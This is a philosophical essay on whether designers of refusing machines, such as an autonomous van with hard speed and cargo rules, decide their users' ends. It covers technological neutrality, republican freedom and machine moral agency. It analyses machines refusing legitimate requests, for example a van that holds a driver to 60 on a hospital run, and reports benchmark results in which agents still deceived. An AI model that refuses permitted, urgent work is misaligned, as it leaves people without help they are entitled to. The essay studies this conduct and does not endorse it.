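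A technology can influence a decision without refusing anything. Verbeek discusses ultrasound scans in pregnancy, which make it easy to measure the thickness of the back of a fetus's neck, an indicator of the risk of Down's syndrome. The scan presents the fetus in terms of health and disease, and parents who have it may face a decision about abortion that they would not otherwise have faced. *The Technological Mediation of Morality* concludes that technologies help to form the moral subject. The van might have a comparable effect if its screen displayed "hospital 18 minutes, ambulance 14 minutes". That display could influence the owner's next decision more than the refusal does.

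Pols (2013), in *How artefacts influence our actions*, holds that an artefact affects what a person does because facts about it change her reasons for acting. On this account, the refusal gives the owner a reason to telephone for an ambulance and removes her reason for shouting at the van. It does not change her reason for hurrying, which is that her husband is ill. Pols adds that this account also helps explain why artefacts sometimes fail to influence people as their designers expected.

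Latour and Verbeek therefore support step 2 less than they seem to. If even a hammer changes the ends of whoever picks it up, a van that obeys every order also changes its owner's ends, perhaps more than one that refuses. An obedient van might give its owner a taste for speed. Their argument applies to all technology, so it gives no special reason to say that a refusing machine determines its user's ends.

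A designer also does not determine a user's ends by building a machine that refuses. Latour denies that anybody controls the changes that techniques bring about. Verbeek says that an artefact's effects depend on its users and on its own unforeseen features as well as on its designer. Inventors first developed the telephone as an aid for people who were hard of hearing, and the revolving door, meant to keep out draughts, also kept out people in wheelchairs. Verbeek rejects *technological determinism*, the view that technologies settle their users' behaviour by themselves, because of this unpredictability. The designer of a speed rule can be very confident that the van will not do 90, but can hardly predict that its owner will give up one-hour deliveries and come to prefer a quieter life.

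### Selecting an end for the user

When a machine refuses a request, it normally leaves the user to decide what to do instead. If the van refuses to drive at 90, nobody has decided that she should go home or wait for an ambulance. If she has no other vehicle, she has fewer ways to save her husband, but saving him is still the end she chose.

A refusal could select an end by elimination if it left only one that the user could reach. Whether this happens depends greatly on how the designer writes the norms. A van with a list of forbidden cargoes will carry anything the designer did not think of, such as stage scenery or a neighbour's beehives, whereas a van with a list of permitted cargoes will carry only the items on it. The shorter the permitted list, the closer the designer comes to choosing the user's ends. The designer of a van that drove only between one warehouse and one supermarket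 would come very close, although the owner could still decide whether to use it.

It also matters whether the rules mention purposes. The van's rules concern speed, place and cargo, so the planner can apply them without information about users' purposes. A language model in the van's voice assistant could take purposes into account. Suppose a passenger asks for a lift to an address and mentions that he wants to frighten his former wife. The assistant might refuse him but accept an identical trip from a passenger who is visiting his sister. In that case, the designer has directly sorted users' ends into acceptable and unacceptable ones. But the refusal does not give the first passenger a new purpose, and he can still achieve the old one by not mentioning it next time.

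Machines come closer to selecting ends when they act unasked. Susskind told Truthout that a self-driving car might automatically pull over for the police when its passenger would rather not stop. At that moment, the car would be serving the purposes of the police. A van that detected a passenger's heart attack and changed course for the hospital without an order would be acting on an end that its designer chose in advance. But such interventions are distinct from refusals, and a machine could do either without the other.

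### How much room a norm set leaves

The work of John Hooker, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University, can support the view that refusals merely limit a user's ends rather than determine them. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) argues that ethics places only "fairly modest constraints on behavior". He treats ethics largely as a test of whether a person's reasons are coherent. Someone who lies merely for convenience fails, because if everyone did so, nobody would believe the lies and they would stop being useful. A great many ways of life pass the test, and ethical people can differ enormously in their tastes and ambitions.

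Hooker was writing about how an ethical agent may behave, not about what machines should let users do. The claim would also apply to machines if their norms excluded only what ethics excludes. A van owner could then start a flower shop or move house, and would lose only ends she ought not to pursue anyway.

Real norm sets are unlikely to match ethics that closely. Hooker's test applies to reasons for acting, while the van's rules depend on its speed, location and cargo. The rules therefore let through stolen televisions and stop a dying man. Hooker also points out that ethics leaves designers free to give a machine any "culture" or "personality", along with goals of its own. So even if ethics restricts users very little, a manufacturer could restrict them more, for example by having its vans refuse deliveries for a competitor.

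Another of Hooker's principles gives a better measure, namely that preventing unethical behaviour does not violate a person's autonomy if the coercion prevents only that behaviour. This allows seizing the arm of a man who is about to mug somebody, but not tying up and gagging a woman to stop her from falsifying her tax return, because that also prevents many innocent acts. The rule about small crates does quite well by this standard, since it stops cruelty and little else. A speed rule without exceptions does worse, because it prevents the hospital run as well as reckless driving.

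Hooker also treats decisions as conditional. Someone who steps into the street has usually decided to cross if no car is coming, so a bystander who pulls her away from a car she has not seen does not go against her decision. The owner has presumably decided to drive at 90 if nobody is on the road. If the van braked for a cyclist she had not noticed, it would be following her decision, but it goes against that decision when it holds her to 60 on an empty road.

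A simpler reply is that a law against murder and a lock on a jeweller's door also exclude ends, but neither the legislator nor the locksmith chooses what the would-be murderer or burglar does instead. Verbeek makes a similar point to critics who think that steering people with technology threatens human dignity. He writes that few people protest against the ban on murder, and asks why they should object to a speed bump where children play.

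The comparison shows that one can exclude ends without choosing any, but it is weaker as a defence of the van. A law, as Hildebrandt says, can be violated. In an ordinary car the owner could break the speed limit and explain herself to a court afterwards, but the van would not let her. A lock does use force, but it normally keeps other people out and opens for its owner. The van's norm set is more like a lock on her own front door to which the manufacturer kept the key. Verbeek concedes another difference, that laws are made democratically and design decisions generally are not.

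### Counting the options removed

If refusals limit ends, we should be able to measure how much. One method is to count the options a norm set removes, but the result depends on which options one counts. If the planner considers two speeds and two routes to the hospital, the van's norms remove three of the four combinations, or 75%. If it considers nine speeds, from 10 to 90 in steps of ten, they remove 12 of 18, or 67%. If one instead counts destinations, and 5 of the 1,000 addresses the van can reach lie in the closed zone, the same norms remove 0.5% of the owner's options, and only after dark.

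All of these figures are correct. The first two concern ways of making one trip, and the third concerns destinations, which are closer to what people mean by ends. A manufacturer that wanted its norm set to look harmless would quote the third.

Counting also treats every option as equally important. Pols writes of both the number and the quality of the options that artefacts make available, and one way to include quality is to ask how much worse the user's best option has become. If O is her option set without the refusal and v is the value of an option to her, the loss is

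$$L = \max_{a \in O} v(a) - \max_{a \in O \setminus R} v(a)$$

Suppose the husband's chance of survival is 80% if he arrives after 12 minutes, 75% after 15 and 70% after 18. If the couple have no other vehicle, the refusal lowers his chance by 10 percentage points. If they can use the neighbour's car, it lowers it by 5, and if they have a second car of their own, it makes no difference. On an ordinary delivery, the same refusal causes a delay of a few minutes. This fits the sense that the owner loses far more through the van's refusals on one night than in the rest of the year.

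But the formula gives an odd result for a van that could somehow tell each day which trip its owner would value most, and refused all others. Her loss would always be zero because her best option would always remain, yet she would never have anything to decide. The formula measures how well she can do, whereas a plain count of her options would at least show that she has only one. Neither measure reflects who removed the options, or whether that person could remove more tomorrow.

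### Power that nobody uses

In the republican tradition in political philosophy, a person is unfree when somebody else has unchecked power to interfere with her, even if they never use it. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he likes. Even if the master never refuses him anything, the slave is unfree because everything he does depends on the master's continuing goodwill.

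Susskind applied these ideas to technology in his book *The Digital Republic*, the subject of Democracy Paradox's *Jamie Susskind Explains How to Use Republican Ideals to Govern Technology* (2023). He sees the private power of technology companies as the main threat. In his view, programmers can dominate other people even when they act in good faith, and the mere possibility of coercion is a serious problem. He therefore thinks it is not enough to rely on the goodwill of companies or on competition between them.

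Two hypothetical vans have identical norms. The first van's manufacturer fixed the norms at the factory and cannot change them. The second van's manufacturer can change them remotely at any time, but changes nothing in the first year. If freedom is measured by counting options, the two owners are equally free that year. On the republican view, the second owner is less free, because she can carry beehives only for as long as the manufacturer lets her.

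The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls products that stay under their maker's control after the sale "tethered appliances". H2O, a publisher of online casebooks, assigns his pages on them together with those on "perfect enforcement", in which a system enforces its own rules. A designer who combines the two can change the rules of a product already sold and have it enforce them, which a builder of speed bumps cannot do. The manufacturer could add beehives to the forbidden list overnight for every van it has sold, or for one customer who criticised it. A government could also order it to do so. The owner therefore can predict little about what her van will refuse next year from what she accepted when she bought it.

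Remote control can also help users. The manufacturer could correct a wrong speed limit on the map or add an exception for medical emergencies, and its staff might even release the van from the speed rule on the hospital night. Nobody could make these changes to the factory-fixed van. A republican would reply that an owner who has to plead with a call centre for her husband's life is in much the same position as the slave with the kindly master, even if the call centre always agrees.

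A sceptic may object that this makes nearly everyone unfree, since the makers of phones and computers can change them remotely too. Republicans can largely accept that, because they want the power checked, not necessarily abolished. For example, a manufacturer might have to let owners accept safety repairs without accepting new prohibitions. Hildebrandt argues that technology that enforces rules in a constitutional democracy must give people a way to contest how it applies them. Susskind discusses audits in which a trusted outsider inspects a company's algorithm without publishing it, but warns against giving the state too much of this power. With such checks, the second van's owner might be no less free than the first's.

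The republican view is thus right that the owner of the second van lost something, because she had no assurance that she could go on pursuing whatever purposes she liked. But she did pursue them throughout the first year, so her ends were not determined for her.

### The sense that step 2 can support

Step 2 is defensible if "determine" means setting limits. A designer who installs hard constraints decides which ends the van will not serve and which means it will not supply. When the user has no alternative, he also decides that she will not reach her end at all. If he can update the norm set without any check, she can pursue even her remaining ends only with his permission. Each of these powers shows that the choice is not wholly hers.

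The evidence does not support the stronger claim that the designer of a refusing machine chooses the user's ends, except for machines that have very short lists of permitted actions or that act without being asked. The designer may help to change what the user wants, but so may the designer of an obedient machine, and neither has much control over the result.

This limits the support for step 4, because "whoever fixes which ends a machine will serve" could mean the person who sets the range of permitted ends or the person who chooses one within it. To make the designer responsible for the transport of stolen televisions as well as for the slow drive to hospital, step 4 needs a further reason why setting the range should make him answerable for what users choose within it.

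## Is a refusing machine still a neutral tool?

If a hard constraint only limits a user's ends, a manufacturer may still call its van a neutral tool with a few safety features, and insist that the owner alone is responsible for what she does with it. Step 3 of the argument for the designer's responsibility is that the van is not neutral. It depends on step 2 and on step 1, the claim that a neutral tool leaves the choice of ends to its user. Philosophers of technology usually mean something else by "neutral", which affects how much follows from step 3.

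### Neutral between ends, or free of values

Taken literally, step 1 would leave no neutral tools, because every tool is unable to do some things. A hammer cannot take a sick man to hospital, and a train can go only where there are rails. Step 1 is more useful if it counts a tool as neutral unless its maker deliberately stopped it from doing something it could otherwise do, in order to rule out certain uses. An ordinary van is neutral in this sense, but the refusing van is not, because it would do 90 if its designer had not added the speed rule.

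Philosophers debate whether a technology can carry moral values of its own. Supporters of the *neutrality thesis* hold that it cannot, and that only its uses can be good or bad. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) collects popular statements of this thesis. Noam Chomsky reportedly remarked that a hammer does not care whether someone builds a house with it or crushes a skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry noted that GPS began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas.

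A machine that refuses some uses is not neutral between its user's ends, but the refusal may serve no moral value. A van that refuses parcels from its manufacturer's competitors, for example, does so for profit. A machine can also have moral values built into it without refusing its users anything. The furnaces of the Nazi death camps refused nothing to the people who ran them, yet the philosopher Eric Katz, whose analysis Miller discusses in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, concludes that the evil was part of the design. He points out that the furnaces had extra chambers to burn bodies faster and, unlike ordinary crematoria, did not keep the ashes of different people apart.

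Step 3 could therefore be true even if the neutrality thesis were also true. The thesis still matters to the argument because designers can use it to pass responsibility on. Miller cites Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, who presented himself at Nuremberg as concerned only with the technical side of building. Speer later admitted to exploiting the same attitude in his technicians, who had few scruples because their work seemed morally neutral.

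### Versions of the thesis

Heyndels reads the thesis as a claim about possibility: no technological artefact could embody a moral value. A single possible counterexample would refute this, so a critic can agree that hammers are neutral. He also mentions a weaker version, on which artefacts do embody values but these always conflict and cancel out. The van's protection of pedestrians would then offset the danger to the owner's husband. Heyndels doubts that adding up values this way makes sense. Even if it does, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the total were zero for every machine.

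Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, point out that "laden with values" is a metaphor, since nobody thinks fairness literally sits inside a machine. They take the neutrality thesis to mean that a design alone gives no reason to expect results that fit a moral value, because any such fit comes from how people use the thing. The van is a problem for this version, because someone who knew nothing about the owner except which van she drives could predict that she will not hit a pedestrian with it at 90.

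Another version concerns users' preferences. The philosopher David Morrow formulated it in order to criticise it, and an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) takes it from him. On this version, a technology has bad results only if people have vicious preferences about its use or decent users act out of ignorance. It has good results only if people's preferences are at least decent or vicious users act out of ignorance.

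Morrow objects that technology makes some options easier, which can lead decent people to cause harm collectively. Industrial trawlers make it easy for each fishing crew to take a little too much, and the fish stock collapses although no crew meant any harm. The IEET essay gives this objection only partial support, because a fisherman who knows what overfishing does may deserve some blame for joining in.

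The van is a clearer counterexample than the trawler. On the hospital night, the owner wants to save her husband and knows exactly what the van is doing. If he dies because it held to 60, the bad result comes from neither vice nor ignorance on her part. Now suppose her son wants to race through a village at 90, knows the risk to people crossing and does not care. The van holds him to 60 and nobody gets hurt, so the result is good even though his preference is bad. A defender could credit the designer's decent preferences for this, but that would undermine the claim that everything depends on the user.

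In *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, Peterson and Spahn (2010) defend the much more modest thesis that a technology can affect whether an action is right or wrong but is never a moral agent or responsible for its effects.

### Pitt's demand to see the value

The philosopher Joseph Pitt gave the best-known explicit defence of neutrality in 2014, under a title that begins "Guns don't kill, people kill". Miller reconstructs it in three lines:

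1. If artefacts embody values in more than a trivial sense, it must be possible to identify those values empirically from the artefacts.
2. It is not possible.
3. So artefacts embody no values, or do so only in a trivial sense.

Pitt's target was a famous story about the New York planner Robert Moses. According to the political theorist Langdon Winner, Moses built the overpasses on the Long Island parkways too low for buses, so that Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport could not reach the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but both sides use it as an illustration. Pitt imagines a drawing of an overpass that gives its height and the depth of its roadbed, and he asks how anyone could tell that one number is a human value and the other is not. The finished bridge is bricks and pavement, which have a colour and a weight, and values have neither. People also find different values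 in the same object. A football stadium may represent prestige to a university president and a step towards a career to a player.

Pitt accepts that values enter design when engineers weigh safety against cost. But people weigh such things in all their decisions, so he thinks we learn nothing in particular about technology from this.

A programmer could try to meet Pitt's challenge by opening the van's software and pointing to the line that compares its speed with the limit. Pitt could answer that the line contains a number, just like the drawing, and that the figure 60 no more shows concern for pedestrians than the height of a bridge shows racism.

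Miller rejects both premises. He argues that values need not be identifiable, since built-in values often work because people overlook them. For example, raised dividers on city benches keep homeless people from lying down, but most passers-by see only armrests. He also gives the example of a blind admirer of archery, who values excellence in archers but cannot recognise it.

He offers a test in response to the claim that nobody can identify values in artefacts. An artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and if those features have no other reasonable justification. The van's rule about small crates passes, because it exists to prevent cruelty and it is hard to think of another reason to measure crates of live animals but not crates of shoes. The speed rule is less clear, since a manufacturer might want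 slower vans to save fuel. But following the posted limit street by street would be an odd way to save fuel, and an investigator could count that as evidence that the rule embodies a value.

Miller answers the charge of triviality by pointing out that things last. If Winner's story is true, the bridges kept buses out long after public opinion had turned against segregation. Software can last too. In 2016, computers from the 1970s with eight-inch floppy disks still helped to control the American nuclear arsenal, and organisations are often afraid to replace old code because nobody remembers what all of it does. The argument from durability fits a van whose manufacturer fixed its norms at the factory better than one that receives updates every month. Durability is probably not the whole answer, though, because a forbidden cargo list that governed every van on the road would hardly be trivial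 even if it lasted only a week.

Heyndels agrees that Pitt is wrong but thinks several of these replies fail. The blind admirer might well recognise a good archer from how the archer talks about archery or how steadily he draws the bow. Pitt also need not mean that everybody can identify a value. Whether a social network boosts its owner's posts is an empirical question, even though only programmers could tell from the code. The benches fail as a counterexample for a similar reason, because somebody can still identify a value that is hard to spot. To refute the first premise, Miller would need a value that an artefact embodies but no one could ever identify.

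Heyndels's own answer is that Pitt mistakes artefacts for mere matter. A hammer, unlike a lump of iron, can be a bad example of its kind, so a full description of an artefact has to say what it is for. Researchers routinely discover what things are for, as biologists do with hearts and historians do with bridges, which is why historians can argue over the evidence about Moses. Heyndels sees nothing mysterious in saying that a bench embodies a moral attitude once we know that a city put spikes on it to stop homeless people sleeping there.

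This works well for the van. Although the number 60 is not itself a value, an investigator could read the design documents, test the van on different roads, and delete the rule to see what changes. A voice assistant that runs on a trained language model is harder to investigate because no single line of its code contains the norm. The investigator would have to rely on the developer's written policy and the assistant's responses to test requests. Pitt's one remaining reply is that all this evidence reveals what the designer values and nothing about the van.

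### Whether the designer must intend the value

Critics of the neutrality thesis disagree about when an artefact embodies a value. Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes hold that its designers must have intended the value. On their account, a sea dike embodies safety because engineers designed it to protect people from floods and it does protect them. A kitchen knife may help someone eat well, but it does not embody health, because nobody designed it for health in particular.

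In Michael Klenk's view, an artefact can have values that its designer did not intend. It is enough that the artefact makes certain actions possible or likely and that there is reason to welcome or oppose this. According to Heyndels, Klenk objects that an account based on the designer's intentions cannot explain how an artefact's values change, since nobody can change what a designer once intended. The two accounts lead to different conclusions about physically identical vans.

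| Case | If intention is required | If effects are enough |
|---|---|---|
| The designer adds the speed rule to protect pedestrians, and it does | Safety | Safety |
| The designer adds it only to cut insurance costs, and it protects pedestrians anyway | No moral value | Safety |
| The designer adds the crate rule to prevent cruelty, but owners hire older vans and the animals fare no better | No moral value | No moral value |
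| The voice assistant misunderstands one regional accent and wrongly refuses its speakers more often | No moral value | Unfairness |

The last row has real counterparts, such as the HP camera Miller describes, which in 2009 followed a white woman's face but not a black man's, presumably without anyone having planned it. If only intended values counted, a careless designer could call such a product neutral. Heyndels avoids this by counting what the designer intended, what most people do with the product, and any harmful functions nobody intended. He adds that a designer's ignorance can be blameworthy. On his account, embodied values can also change. If the residents near the shrine later kept the zone closed mainly to exclude poorer visitors, the rule would come to embody exclusion.

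Klenk's account fits refusals a little awkwardly, because it is about what an artefact enables people to do, and a refusal takes an ability away from the user. The good effects are on other people: the speed rule enables pedestrians to cross safely, and the closed zone lets residents walk to the shrine in peace. How the account should treat the owner's slow drive to hospital is less clear, because the van still takes her there, but not as fast as it could. A sensible extension would also consider which abilities an artefact withholds and whether there is reason to regret it. The speed rule would then embody something good and something bad, and how much of each would depend on how often people need to hurry.

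### Machines that rank their options

Swoboda and Lauwaert argue against Pitt from his own definition of a value, which is someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that moves them to act. A bridge doesn't endorse or decide anything, so it has no values by this definition. But some software chooses between options, which requires ranking them. If it ranks them by how honest or harmful they are and acts on the ranking, then the ranking does much of what Pitt says values do.

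Swoboda and Lauwaert claim embodied values only for *explicit ethical agents*, machines that compare their options with some internal representation of the norm. Without this condition, even a cash machine would qualify, since it displays the correct balance. But it does so only because it has no way to lie, and James Moor, a philosopher of computing, called such a machine an *implicit ethical agent*.

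The van's planner falls between the two. It compares each action with a rule, but the rule specifies a speed, and nothing in the software represents the safety of pedestrians. A van with an engine too weak to pass 60 is clearly like the cash machine. The argument from ranking is therefore weakest for some of the firmest constraints, and defenders of step 3 need the argument from functions for those. The argument from ranking applies much better to software that weighs "do no harm" against other principles and picks the least bad action.

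The evidence that such ranking changes behaviour comes from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023. It has 134 text games in which the player reads a scene and picks what to do next. Pan's team labelled the scenes and actions for 13 categories of wrongdoing, such as killing, stealing and deception. In one scene, a friend distracts an enemy who is holding the player at gunpoint, and the player can shoot the enemy, seize his rifle or kick his legs away. The game rewards eliminating the enemy, so software trained only to collect rewards tends to shoot.

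Pan's team gave one such agent an "artificial conscience". This was a language model trained on ordinary people's moral judgments, which gave every available action a score for immorality. The score then reduced the reward the agent expected from the action. In simplified form,

$$\text{adjusted reward} = \text{expected reward} - k \times \text{immorality}$$

where k sets how much the conscience counts. Suppose that shooting promises a reward of 10 and has an immorality score of 2, while kicking promises 7 and scores 0. If k is 1, shooting still wins by 8 to 7. If k is 2, kicking wins by 7 to 6.

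Swoboda and Lauwaert report that the agent with the conscience did better than the one without it in ten categories and worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. They suggest that its training examples did not clearly mark white lies as wrong, and that betrayal may sometimes have been the better choice in the story, but they had no access to the data and could not check. Pan's team also tried simply instructing GPT-4, then a leading language model, to behave well. This made it marginally worse on deception and better on everything else. It behaved best when they also told it not to care about the game's achievements, some of which require cruelty.

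These results support less than Swoboda and Lauwaert claim. They say the agents' decisions consistently fit moral values, but an agent that steals less often than an amoral one may still steal often. By their own test of whether a design makes a result likely, the agent with the conscience did not embody honesty, though it may have embodied other values, so each value has to be checked separately. The conscience also only penalized bad actions, so a large enough reward could outweigh the penalty. Finally, the agents were playing games for themselves rather than refusing anyone's orders.

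The experiments are also old for this field. Good results in text games may not carry over to a van, since *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* found a gap between chat and robot control.

### Three replies

Pitt's remaining reply was that the values belong to the designer. Peterson and Spahn similarly hold that technologies are passive and that the active party is whoever decides to produce or sell them. This is partly right, since the van never chose to care about pedestrians. But the van would go on enforcing the speed rule if its designer died or changed his mind, so the rule operates independently of his attitudes. More importantly, this reply does not help a manufacturer that wants to pass responsibility to its customers. If the values are the designer's, that is a reason to hold the designer responsible when the tool acts on them.

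A manufacturer might say instead that its van is neutral among permitted purposes, since it carries flowers and stolen televisions alike. This is true, but it would be true of any filter, however biased. A library that had removed every book critical of the government could still lend the remaining books to anyone. The reply does usefully limit step 3, however. The refusing van is exactly as neutral about stolen televisions as an ordinary van, because its norms don't cover stolen goods. A van with a short list of permitted cargoes is different, because somebody has considered and approved each item.

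The most technical reply is that the same machinery could enforce the opposite norms. In 2018 the roboticists Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield warned that a robot built to behave ethically is easy to turn into an unethical one. Software that can predict which action would help a person can, after a small change, pick the one that would harm her. The formula for the van's planner also does not restrict what the set of forbidden actions, V(s), can contain, so a perverse manufacturer could forbid every speed below the limit.

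This shows that the planner is neutral between norm sets. But the owner bought a van with one particular norm set installed, and that van will not race through a village. Miller notes Winner's distinction between features of a type of technology and features found only in particular examples of it, which applies here. Similarly, a signed contract is not neutral between the parties, even though the paper it is written on is neutral between contracts. Even the planner alone is not quite neutral in the sense used in step 1. The user cannot remove a hard constraint that the designer puts into V(s), so the machinery gives the designer's decision priority over the user's from the start.

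### What is left of neutrality

The thesis is hard to dispute in its most literal form, since nobody will find fairness by weighing the van or taking it apart, but its critics never expected to. If an artefact's function is part of what it is, then the crate rule is a counterexample to the claim that no artefact could embody a moral value. Someone who insists that artefacts are only matter can keep that claim, but then cannot explain what makes a hammer a bad hammer.

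Peterson and Spahn's modest thesis, that technology affects how we should judge actions, holds up much better. They imagine a terrorist who presses a button on a suitcase, intending to kill ten million people. If the suitcase contains an atomic bomb, ten million people die, and if it is empty, nothing happens. The intention is the same in both cases, but they argue that the bomb's presence can determine whether the action is wrong. The bomb itself is neither an agent nor to blame. Someone who thinks intentions matter more than results may judge the man with the empty suitcase more harshly than Peterson and Spahn do, but will still agree that the bomb matters.

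Everything the van does on the hospital night is compatible with this. Its speed rule changes the effect of the owner's order. Shouting "drive at 90" would endanger pedestrians if the van obeyed, but it endangers nobody when the van refuses. Peterson and Spahn also hold that only actions can be right or wrong, not the sets of options from which people choose. But they grant that creating a set of options is itself an action, so we can judge designers for it, and their work consists largely of deciding what users can do. One can therefore accept their thesis, call the van a neutral tool and still hold its manufacturer responsible for the speed rule.

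Step 3 is true in step 1's sense of "neutral", but it removes the manufacturer's excuse only for requests that the van's norm set excludes. For everything else the owner does with the van, the defence that a tool serves any purpose equally well is as strong as before. Peterson and Spahn's thesis depends on the claim that no artefact is a moral agent. That claim is easy to accept for a bomb in a suitcase, but harder to accept for a machine that compares its options with a moral model and then refuses a request.

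## Is the machine itself a moral agent?

When the van keeps to 60 on the hospital night, its owner would probably say that the van refused her. She could also say that the manufacturer did, since the software only applied the manufacturer's rule. The choice between these descriptions matters because step 4 of the argument for the designer's responsibility assumes that only people can be responsible. If the van were a *moral agent*, able to act for moral reasons and to answer for what it does, the manufacturer could try to blame the van.

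In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, Brey (2014) writes that philosophers usually expect a moral agent to meet three conditions: it can reason and act with reference to right and wrong, other people expect it to behave morally, and it is responsible for its actions. An autonomous van easily meets the second condition, because pedestrians expect it not to hit them. The dispute is over whether a machine could meet the other two.

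### Four kinds of ethical agent

A cash machine that cannot misstate a balance fits one of the four categories Moor sets out in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*.

| Kind | What defines it | Example | Corresponding van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions have good or bad effects, intended or not | Robot camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduce the exploitation of child riders | Any van that takes a patient to hospital |
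| Implicit ethical agent | Its design has ethical considerations built in | A cash machine that limits daily withdrawals | The van with the speed rule |
| Explicit ethical agent | It processes ethical information and resolves conflicts between principles | A future robot that shares out aid after a disaster | A van that weighs the husband's life against the risk to pedestrians |
| Full ethical agent | It also has consciousness, intentionality and free will | A normal adult human | None |

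Moor writes that explicit agents act "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". He recommends that researchers aim for them, since full agents may never exist and implicit ones are too limited. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) adds that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. A planner with a fixed ranking of "avoid harm" above "obey the speed limit" would be somewhere between them.

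Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, classes most current AI applications, including autonomous vehicles and content filters, as implicit agents because developers hard-code the systems' moral behaviour as safety constraints. This classification fits the van's planner well but is less convincing for the voice assistant, which learned to refuse through training.

Moor suggests testing whether a robot is a competent ethical decision-maker by comparing its decisions with people's or by asking it to justify its own. He prefers the second method because people disagree about which decisions are right. But a machine could offer an excellent justification that had nothing to do with why it acted. This worry is more pressing now than when he proposed the method in the 2000s, because language models can write fluent moral arguments on request.

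### A test from outside

Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, object that Moor's classification requires people to look inside machines that may be too complex to inspect. They propose a test that an outside observer can apply. It concerns whether a machine meets people's expectations of ethical conduct, not whether it has an ethical theory. In a given situation, a machine is an explicit ethical agent if it meets two conditions:

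1. The theory that best predicts the machine's behaviour marks some of the available actions as ethical.
2. Nobody can guarantee that the machine will always choose one of those actions.

The first condition excludes a learning system whose behaviour fits no ethical theory. The second excludes a machine that is certain to comply, because it makes no ethical decision of its own. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues call such a machine an implicit agent, and they put a vehicle fitted with Arkin's ethical governor in the same class. Their definition is narrower than Moor's, which includes the device that warns pilots they are near the ground, although a pilot can ignore the warning.

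Their main example is a robotic floor cleaner whose manufacturer cannot guarantee that it will never push a toddler down the stairs. The manufacturer could sell it as an implicit agent, with a label clearly telling parents to supervise it. If the cleaner then pushed a toddler, it would only have done what its program made it do, and any blame would belong to people such as the developers or the parents.

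Alternatively, the manufacturer could give the cleaner some ability to predict the consequences of its actions and choose between them. Observers might find that the best theory of its behaviour is that it avoids pushing toddlers. They would still have no guarantee that it always will, because homes are too varied for anyone to check every case. But Dyrkolbotn and colleagues say that if this cleaner pushed a toddler, it would have done something wrong unless it had "a good excuse". If someone could prove that it would never push a toddler in any possible situation, it would be an implicit agent again.

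They also state the distinction formally. Let A be the actions open to the machine, G those that meet people's ethical expectations, and C those that would show a defect because the manufacturer promised they would not happen. One requirement for an explicit agent is

$$(A \setminus G) \setminus C \neq \varnothing$$

This means the machine could do at least one wrong thing that would not be a defect. The van with the speed rule cannot do this by speeding, because its manufacturer guarantees the rule and driving at 90 would be a software failure. Suppose a second manufacturer promises only that its van will always consider the danger to other people before it speeds. If that van considered the danger and then drove at 90 past a crowd leaving the shrine, it would act wrongly while still doing what its manufacturer promised.

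The formal version assumes that no defective action is ever ethically permitted. The hospital example casts doubt on this. If a software fault let the first van reach 90 on the empty road, the van would be defective, yet it might do what a good driver would have done. Under this assumption, the van's action would still be impermissible because it departed from what the manufacturer promised.

The second condition is also too easy to meet. A van that uses blurred camera images to detect crates of animals will usually refuse small crates, but nobody can guarantee that it always will. This unreliability does not mean that the van exercises judgment. Conversely, List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that choices can be both genuine and predictable. His friends know that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, yet the choice is still his. Similarly, an honest person is still a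 moral agent even if everyone can rely on them not to steal. The test therefore helps identify what a manufacturer cannot guarantee about a machine's behaviour, but it does not show that the machine is a moral agent.

### Defects and bad decisions

The end of the guarantee matters for product liability, the branch of law that makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues argue that if a machine breaks a norm its design was supposed to guarantee, that is evidence of a defect. A toaster that electrocutes someone has malfunctioned rather than attempted murder, even if it can also give clever advice on diet. Similarly, if the first van hit a cyclist at 90, the cyclist could point to the speed rule and show that it had failed.

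A cyclist hit by the second van would have a harder case. The manufacturer could reply that the van did consider the danger, as promised, but judged it badly. An expert witness might find no faulty part and no error in the code. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues think a court would then have to judge the van's own conduct by something closer to the standard of due care that applies to human drivers.

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues discuss a way to keep the older approach of making somebody pay regardless of fault. A legislature could even give machines legal personhood so that several parties could share the cost. They concede that this might work but expect it to discourage the development of explicit agents. This approach would also give companies little reason to be open about their technology, since nobody would need to find out what went wrong. They prefer new rules that address the machine's decisions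 directly, including some concept of negligence for machines.

Manufacturers could avoid these problems by building only implicit agents, but Dyrkolbotn and colleagues doubt that this is still possible. It would require tight regulation of machine learning wherever it affects ethically important decisions. Also, while a machine can follow "do not exceed 60" without interpreting it, many important norms, such as "drive with due regard for others", are too vague and dependent on context for that.

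Their argument shows that a defect is harder to prove when a norm is left to the machine's judgment, but not that the designer is less responsible. The second manufacturer chose to replace a guarantee with judgment, and we can ask whether that choice was reasonable given how well the van judged in tests. If the choice itself reduced the manufacturer's responsibility, a company could protect itself by promising less. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues partly allow for this, because they say a machine's violation would look culpable if its developers had done their best to prevent it.

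### Agency without a mind

Other philosophers have tried to define agency so that a machine could have it without being conscious. Floridi and Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), begin with the *level of abstraction*, the set of features that an observer chooses to look at. At a given level, something is an agent if it has three properties:

- interactivity, which means that it changes its state in response to a stimulus;
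- autonomy, which means that it can change its state without a stimulus;
- adaptability, which means that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

The van responds to orders and could start a routine check of its brakes unprompted, so it has the first two properties. But it cannot alter its own norm set, which the manufacturer changes remotely, so it lacks adaptability, at least in choosing what to refuse. The machine that Slavkovik and colleagues sketched would have all three properties, because it would form its own patterns of when to consider refusing.

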